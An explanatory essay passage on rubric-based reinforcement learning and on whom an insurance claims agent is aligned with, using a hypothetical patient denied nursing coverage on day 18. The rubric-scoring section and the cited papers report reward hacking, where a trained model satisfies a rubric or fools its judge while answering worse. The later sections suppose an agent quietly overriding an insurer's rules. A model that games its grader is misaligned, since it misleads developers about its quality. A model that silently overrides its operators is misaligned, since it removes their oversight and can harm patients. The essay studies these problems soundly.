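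*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, is an early example. *MetaRubric* (2026) credits it with extending this kind of training to open-ended tasks with criteria specific to each question. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses similar rubrics to test models' answers to health questions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula:

Reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

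The weights are negative for things an answer should avoid, such as invented facts. The developers raise any result below 0 to 0 and lower any result above 1 to 1.

Suppose a company trains a model to write coverage decisions with this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the right decision | 5 | Yes | No |
| Cites the guideline | 3 | No | Yes |
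| Explains how to appeal | 2 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 2 | No | Yes |
| Invents a fact | −4 | No | No |
| Reward | | 5/12 = 0.42 | 7/12 = 0.58 |

Answer B earns the higher reward despite getting the decision wrong, because three easy criteria outweigh the one that matters most. A model trained this way could learn to write clear, well-referenced letters that contain the wrong decision. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* when a model earns more reward while moving further from what its designers wanted.

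One solution is to group several criteria into a single item that earns credit only if an answer meets all of them. If the four positive criteria were grouped this way, neither answer would earn anything, and the model would have to get the decision right to score at all. But the judge's mistakes would then add up like the reviewer's. With six criteria and a judge that is 97% accurate on each, a perfect answer would get full credit only about 83% of the time.

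#### Meeting the criteria without doing the job

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways that training a model with a rubric can go wrong. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. Better judges help with the first problem but can't fully make up for an incomplete rubric.

The researchers compared a model before and after training. The trained version won when strong judges used the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared overall quality without a rubric. Training can improve the qualities a rubric lists while worsening those it omits, such as accuracy, relevance and brevity. The different results are fairly strong evidence that the model gamed the rubric, although the judges in both comparisons were language models with their own preferences.

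*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the problem during training. Every 20 steps, the usual judge and a stronger one from a different model family grade the same answers. If the usual judge counts many criteria as met that the stronger one does not, the model being trained is probably learning to get the usual judge's approval without meeting the criteria. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge can be wrong too. As a remedy, they leave out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the list keeps changing.

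Other papers try to improve the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair its defects before training begins. *MetaRubric* revises the criteria as the model makes mistakes but keeps the original requirements.

A high rubric score can mislead even when nobody has trained a model to get it. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three commercial models wrote letters to insurers for 45 fictional patients and averaged more than 97% on a rubric. The researchers found no invented clinical facts, but the letters lacked billing codes and other administrative details that insurers need.

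#### Who writes the training rubrics?

HealthBench unusually discloses who wrote its criteria (262 physicians), and OpenAI published them. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, which sells training data, used language models to draft criteria from reference answers. *MetaRubric* describes other methods in which a model learns to write rubrics or grades its own work. One model can therefore write the value specification for another.

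There is little good public evidence about who writes the rubrics used to train commercial models, how they choose the weights, or whether customers can see them. An insurer could publish the guideline it gives a model and still not know what earlier training rewarded. For example, a rubric that gave credit for definite answers but none for pointing out missing facts might encourage a model to fill gaps, as the models did in the Korean test. Seo and colleagues didn't investigate whether training caused that behavior.

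## To whom is a system aligned when it follows a vendor's rubric?

If developers solved all these problems and an insurer's model applied any rubric exactly as written, many people would call the model well aligned. *Alignment* means the fit between an AI system's behaviour and what people want or value, but the people involved in an insurance claim want different things. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) counts the designer, the user and anyone else the system affects among the people whose values matter.

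### One patient on day 18

An insurer uses a language model agent to read claims files and act on them. The insurer gives the agent a vendor's rule that it must end nursing facility coverage on day 18 unless the record shows a complication on the vendor's list. Mrs Clark is recovering from a broken hip. On day 18 she has no listed complication, but she is slowly relearning to walk and still needs skilled care every day, which meets Medicare's test for coverage in this example.

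An agent aligned to the rubric's text ends her coverage. The philosopher Iason Gabriel writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that researchers largely agree they don't want AI to follow instructions this literally. He distinguishes instructions from intentions, preferences and values, and aligning the agent to each of these could lead to a different decision about her coverage.

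The vendor's clinicians may have based the 18 days on average stays and expected someone to assess the patient then, in which case the agent should send her file to a nurse. But the vendor's sales staff may have promised insurers shorter stays and intended her coverage to end at that point. People in the same company can intend different things by a rubric, and the agent usually sees only the text.

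The insurer's intent is just as hard to identify. Its contract promises members what Medicare covers, so officially it wants to keep paying for Mrs Clark's care. If it also scores its staff on length of stay, they could reasonably conclude that it wants her discharged.

The law and her own interests both favour continuing, but the two can diverge for other patients. Mrs Dunn has a listed infection but needs only tablets for it, and Mrs Evans has recovered but has nobody to help her at home.

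| Alignment target | Mrs Clark: needs daily skilled care, no listed complication | Mrs Dunn: listed complication, no daily need | Mrs Evans: neither, but alone at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric's text | End | Continue | End |
| Vendor's intent, if day 18 is a prompt for review | Ask a nurse | Ask a nurse | Ask a nurse |
| Insurer's intent, if it wants to pay for what Medicare covers and no more | Continue | End | End |
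| Law | Continue | May end | May end |
| Patient's interests | Continue | Probably end | Continue, or arrange help at home |

The rubric is too strict with Mrs Clark and too generous to Mrs Dunn, so an agent that follows it harms patients and wastes money. An agent that follows the law treats both women correctly but can still send Mrs Evans home to an empty house.

### Why a rule and its purpose come apart

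Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem, in which one person hires another and can't write down everything the job requires. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes the ideal solution as a complete contingent contract, which would specify what to do in every possible circumstance. Nobody could write one for nursing care, because just 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 1,048,576 ways.

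Real contracts therefore have gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a badly specified goal for an AI system to an incomplete contract. People can work under incomplete contracts because laws, customs and professional norms help fill the gaps. A new nurse given the day-18 rule would probably ask about patients still learning to walk, because she knows what the coverage is for. An automated claims agent may have learned the same thing in training, but the rule contains no instruction to use that knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can use the surrounding norms to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do.

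This theory works better for oversights than for deliberate strictness. If the vendor forgot about slow walkers, an agent could consider what the vendor would have wanted. But if the vendor left them out to save money, understanding its wishes better would only make the agent more confident about ending Mrs Clark's coverage.

*Goodhart's law* concerns what happens once people start to steer by a number. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four ways this can happen, from work by Manheim and Garrabrant. Each could affect the day-18 rule:

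- *Regressional*: the measure matches the goal imperfectly. A vendor that chooses the rule with the biggest savings will tend to choose one that also cuts days patients needed.
- *Extremal*: the relationship changes at the extremes. Cutting stays from 25 days to 18 might mostly remove waiting, while cutting them from 18 to 10 removes therapy.
- *Causal*: the measure and the goal go together, but changing one doesn't change the other. Patients who recover well leave early, but sending a patient home early doesn't make her recover.
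- *Adversarial*: somebody games the measure. A nursing facility that wants to keep getting paid may look harder for listed complications.

The regressional problem is easy to quantify. Suppose a vendor tests many lists of complications on old records and counts the days each would have cut. That total is the sum of wasted days and needed days. If the two vary independently in a bell-shaped way, a list that cuts V more days than average can be expected to cut this many more wasted days:

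V × (variance of wasted days) / (variance of wasted days + variance of needed days)

If the variances are equal, a list that cuts 600 more days than average cuts only about 300 more wasted days. Patients needed the other 300 or so, but the vendor can't tell this from the total.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. The strong form may well apply to nursing stays, because most patients need roughly the usual number of days and a few need weeks more.

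Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the earlier assumption that the gaps between the measure and the goal are unrelated to the goal. That makes the theory more realistic for insurance, where a rule probably makes its largest errors with the frailest patients. They found that this dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when extreme values are rare in both the goal and the gaps. They also give an example with frequent extreme gaps in which pushing the measure too far backfires. These results don't establish whether 18 days is too short, but they are a good reason to check a rule's worst errors as well as its average error.

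Goodhart's law also applies only when somebody puts pressure on a measure. That pressure comes from the people who can adjust the number, choose the list or set staff targets. An agent that ends coverage on day 18 isn't optimising anything. The law therefore explains how a reasonable rule could get worse, but it doesn't show that the rule was wrong from the start.

### Is following the specification enough?

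Neither theory addresses whether the vendor's values should govern Mrs Clark's care at all. A more basic argument does:

1. A system can follow its specification perfectly.
2. The specification can embody values that the people it affects never accepted.
3. A system that imposes such values on people isn't fully aligned.
4. Therefore, following a specification isn't enough for alignment.

People often leave the third step unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

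Perfect conformity is easy to imagine with a rule this simple, since the agent only has to count days and check a list. It is harder to imagine if the list includes "confusion" and Mrs Clark is muddled one evening but clear the next morning. Then no reading of the rule is perfect, and whoever picks one adds a value judgement. Current models also make mistakes with written criteria, as in the Korean cancer drug test. But the argument depends only on perfect conformity being possible, and the problem it describes becomes more important as models improve.

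Whether Mrs Clark accepted the vendor's values depends on what counts as acceptance. She chose the plan and agreed to its terms, but those terms promised what Medicare covers, and she can't have agreed to a limit she never saw. No rule would pass if every patient had to approve of every criterion, so a more reasonable test is whether the people affected, or somebody who answers to them, had a real chance to reject the rule. A confidential cut-off that a vendor chose and the insurer never examined fails this test. California's addiction criteria arguably pass, because elected legislators decided what kind of organisation should write them.

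The third step is the most controversial. An engineer might call a system aligned if it does what its operator wants, and by that definition the agent is aligned with the insurer even if the insurer is cheating Mrs Clark. This definition is consistent, but it leaves open whether anyone else should want such a system. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that researchers have tended to focus on aligning AI with a single operator. Drawing on Gabriel's work, it argues that people have to agree on principles to prevent some of them from imposing their views on the rest.

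*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) quotes a compromise proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: "broad bounds set by society that are hard to break, and then user choice". This works well when the person who chooses also lives with the result. In a claims system, the insurer chooses and the patient bears the consequences, so her safety depends on the bounds set by society.

But the third step is too strong if it implies that every rule patients dislike is wrong. A patient who wants a useless treatment may never accept a refusal, even if the refusal is right. Lack of acceptance is a reason to examine a specification more closely, but it doesn't prove the specification wrong.

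Mrs Clark's case doesn't depend on any of this. Medicare entitles her to coverage, and an agent that followed the rubric perfectly would wrongly deny it. This one case is enough to show that following a specification doesn't guarantee alignment with the law or with the patient. The argument from acceptance matters where Medicare has no criteria of its own, as with admission to long-term care hospitals.

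### The case for following the rule anyway

Defenders of strict conformity can reply that predictable rules protect people from arbitrary judgement. The three Calgary specialists who rated the same hospital admissions agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance, and a patient has little protection if her coverage depends on which reviewer opens her file.

Anthropic accepts much of this in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company writes that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, don't rely on the good sense of whoever follows them, and are harder to manipulate. It thinks rules make most sense when errors are severe, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. All three conditions apply to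 insurance claims. Anthropic still generally prefers judgement, because people can't anticipate every situation when they write a rule.

This is a strong argument for having some rule, but a weaker one for this rule. "Cover her while she needs skilled care every day" is also a rule, though a vaguer one. Predictability helps Mrs Clark only if she knows about day 18 in time to plan for it. The insurer could also keep much of the benefit by guaranteeing approved patients coverage until day 18 and having a person judge each case after that. It would then pay for some days that fast-recovering patients don't need, and decisions about longer stays would vary more.

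A different defence of following the rubric is that a model that overrides it applies values with even less of a mandate. The vendor has customers who can leave, and the insurer answers to a regulator, but no patient or legislator chose the values that a model picked up in training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes the related point that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI wants them to follow a *chain of command*, which ranks instructions by who gave them.

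A mistaken override would also affect many patients. If an agent wrongly departed from the rule in 1% of 100,000 cases, it would make 1,000 mistakes, perhaps all with the same type of patient. Askell and colleagues mention scale as a reason for caution, along with Claude's often limited context and the possibility that someone may be trying to deceive it. A facility that knew what made the agent extend coverage could write its notes to get an extension.

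These are good reasons not to let an agent quietly extend Mrs Clark's coverage. They are much weaker reasons to stop it from pausing to ask a person, because someone with a mandate then makes the decision. The agent can also notice the conflict without having values of its own, by comparing the vendor's rule with Medicare's test, although it could misread either.

### What AI developers tell their models

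Anthropic's constitution calls a company that builds on Claude an *operator* and the person interacting with it a *user*. An insurer that ran its claims agent on Claude would be the operator. Claude should treat the insurer's instructions like those of a relatively trusted employer and generally assume that they have a legitimate business reason. It should give them less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do. Operators may restrict how Claude helps users, but they may not use it as "a tool to actively work against the very users it's interacting with", and by default Claude should never help with clearly illegal actions against users.

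But Mrs Clark may not be a user. If she asks the agent about her coverage in a chat window, she is a user, and Claude should at least tell her what it can't help with so she can look elsewhere. If the agent processes her file overnight, she is a third party. Askell and colleagues still want Claude to consider her wellbeing, and they make exceptions to obeying an operator for illegal acts and significant harm to third parties. So Claude shouldn't knowingly end coverage she is entitled to. But it would have to recognise the violation from a single file, where day 18 may look like an ordinary business rule, and it may not know whether a physician will check the decision.

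The vendor's authority depends on how the insurer supplies the rubric. If Claude merely finds instructions in a document, it should treat them as "information rather than as commands". Once the insurer tells Claude to apply the document, the vendor's criteria carry the insurer's authority. If the instructions are ambiguous, Claude should consider what the insurer, as the operator, would most plausibly want, which seems to rank the insurer's intent above the vendor's. These rules don't cover an operator that has never examined the criteria it passes on.

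When Claude disagrees, Anthropic generally wants it to raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action on its own, ideally before starting the task. For the claims agent, that would mean questioning the day-18 rule before opening the first file, not after ending coverage for fifty patients. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but doesn't fully fit some of its specialised ones, so an insurer using one of those couldn't assume that all of this applies.

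OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers. One of the five values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, which could protect Mrs Clark even when she isn't the user.

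*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that fits the day-18 case well. A model that sticks to the literal wording is least useful in situations that nobody foresaw, but one that secretly guesses at people's true wishes replaces their judgement with its own. It should point out overlooked consequences without treating its guess about what someone would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The same approach applies to developers' instructions. The agent should therefore tell the insurer that Mrs Clark still needs daily care, but not assume that the insurer would agree to keep paying.

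That advice works best when the person who gave an instruction can explain it. An insurer that licensed the day-18 rule may not know why the number is 18, and the vendor, which does know, isn't part of the conversation.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already contained the same admission. These documents are good evidence of what the developers want, but an insurer would still have to test what its agent does.

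Developers can also bind their customers directly. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since November 12, sets requirements for uses that carry an elevated risk of harm to individuals. Anthropic clarified these requirements in areas like health and finance, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The requirements apply whether or not the model detects a conflict. Anthropic can suspend customers who violate the policy, but it would first have to spot a wrongful denial among thousands of ordinary ones.

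A developer that wanted to say more about third parties' criteria would have few outside standards to consult. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on writing model specs and offered some in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Effect on Mrs Clark | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order of precedence | Medicare's test overrides day 18 | The agent must interpret a vague legal test |
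| Duty to flag conflicts | The insurer learns that the rules clash | False alarms |
| Escalation to a person | Somebody reads her file before coverage ends | Reviewers' time and extra days of care |
| Labels for author and evidence | A reviewer can see where the number came from | Constant updating |
| A say for those affected | Patients could have objected to the rule earlier | Slower decisions |

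An order of precedence is the easiest of these to write. The insurer could tell the agent to apply Medicare's rules first, then the member's contract, then its own policies and finally the vendor's criteria. But somebody still has to decide whether, for example, practising stairs with a therapist counts as skilled care. The vendor's rule avoided such questions, and decisions may become less consistent once someone has to answer them. An order of precedence also doesn't help patients when Medicare has no criteria for their case.

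Flagging conflicts leaves the decision to people, but many of the flags will be wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients reach day 18 without a listed complication and 50 of them still need daily skilled care. An agent that catches 90% of those 50 and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others would flag 140 patients, 45 correctly and 95 wrongly. Staff who find that about two in three flags are false may start to dismiss them all. Flags also create a record that the insurer knew about a conflict. That record would help a patient who appeals, but it gives the insurer's lawyers a reason to want the feature turned off.

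Escalation can cover only the flagged cases or all of them. At ten minutes per file, reading the 140 flagged files takes about 23 hours and misses five patients who still need care. Reading all 1,000 takes 167 hours and could find those five too. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, the extra reading costs about $14,300, or $2,900 for each additional patient found, which is less than the cost of a week of nursing care at $500 a day.

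Delay could cost far more. If every patient waited two days past day 18 for an answer, the insurer would spend $950,000 on the 950 who no longer needed the care. Starting the reviews on day 16 would avoid most of this. Medicare Advantage insurers already have to reassess a patient before ending her coverage, so for them the remedy is mainly to give reviewers enough time and let them depart from the number.

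Labels would make an order of precedence easier to apply, because an agent can't rank criteria if it doesn't know who wrote them. A label on the day-18 rule might read "vendor's choice, based on average past stays, no trial". Vendors would have to trace every criterion to its source and recheck the labels for each new edition. They would probably resist, since the labels would reveal how many criteria rest on opinion. Labels can also mislead, because a criterion with a dozen weak studies behind it may look better supported than one with a single good trial.

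Giving affected people a say is the only remedy that directly addresses the problem of acceptance. A panel could decide how many wasted days are worth paying for to protect one patient like Mrs Clark, and might choose day 21 instead of day 18. It should include patients, carers and healthy members, who share the cost of longer stays. Recruiting the panel and explaining the evidence would take time and money with every major revision. The frailest patients would find it hardest to take part, and an insurer that picked the members could probably get the answer it wanted. The panel also couldn't override Medicare, which would still entitle Mrs Clark to coverage on day 19 even if the panel unanimously approved the day-18 rule.
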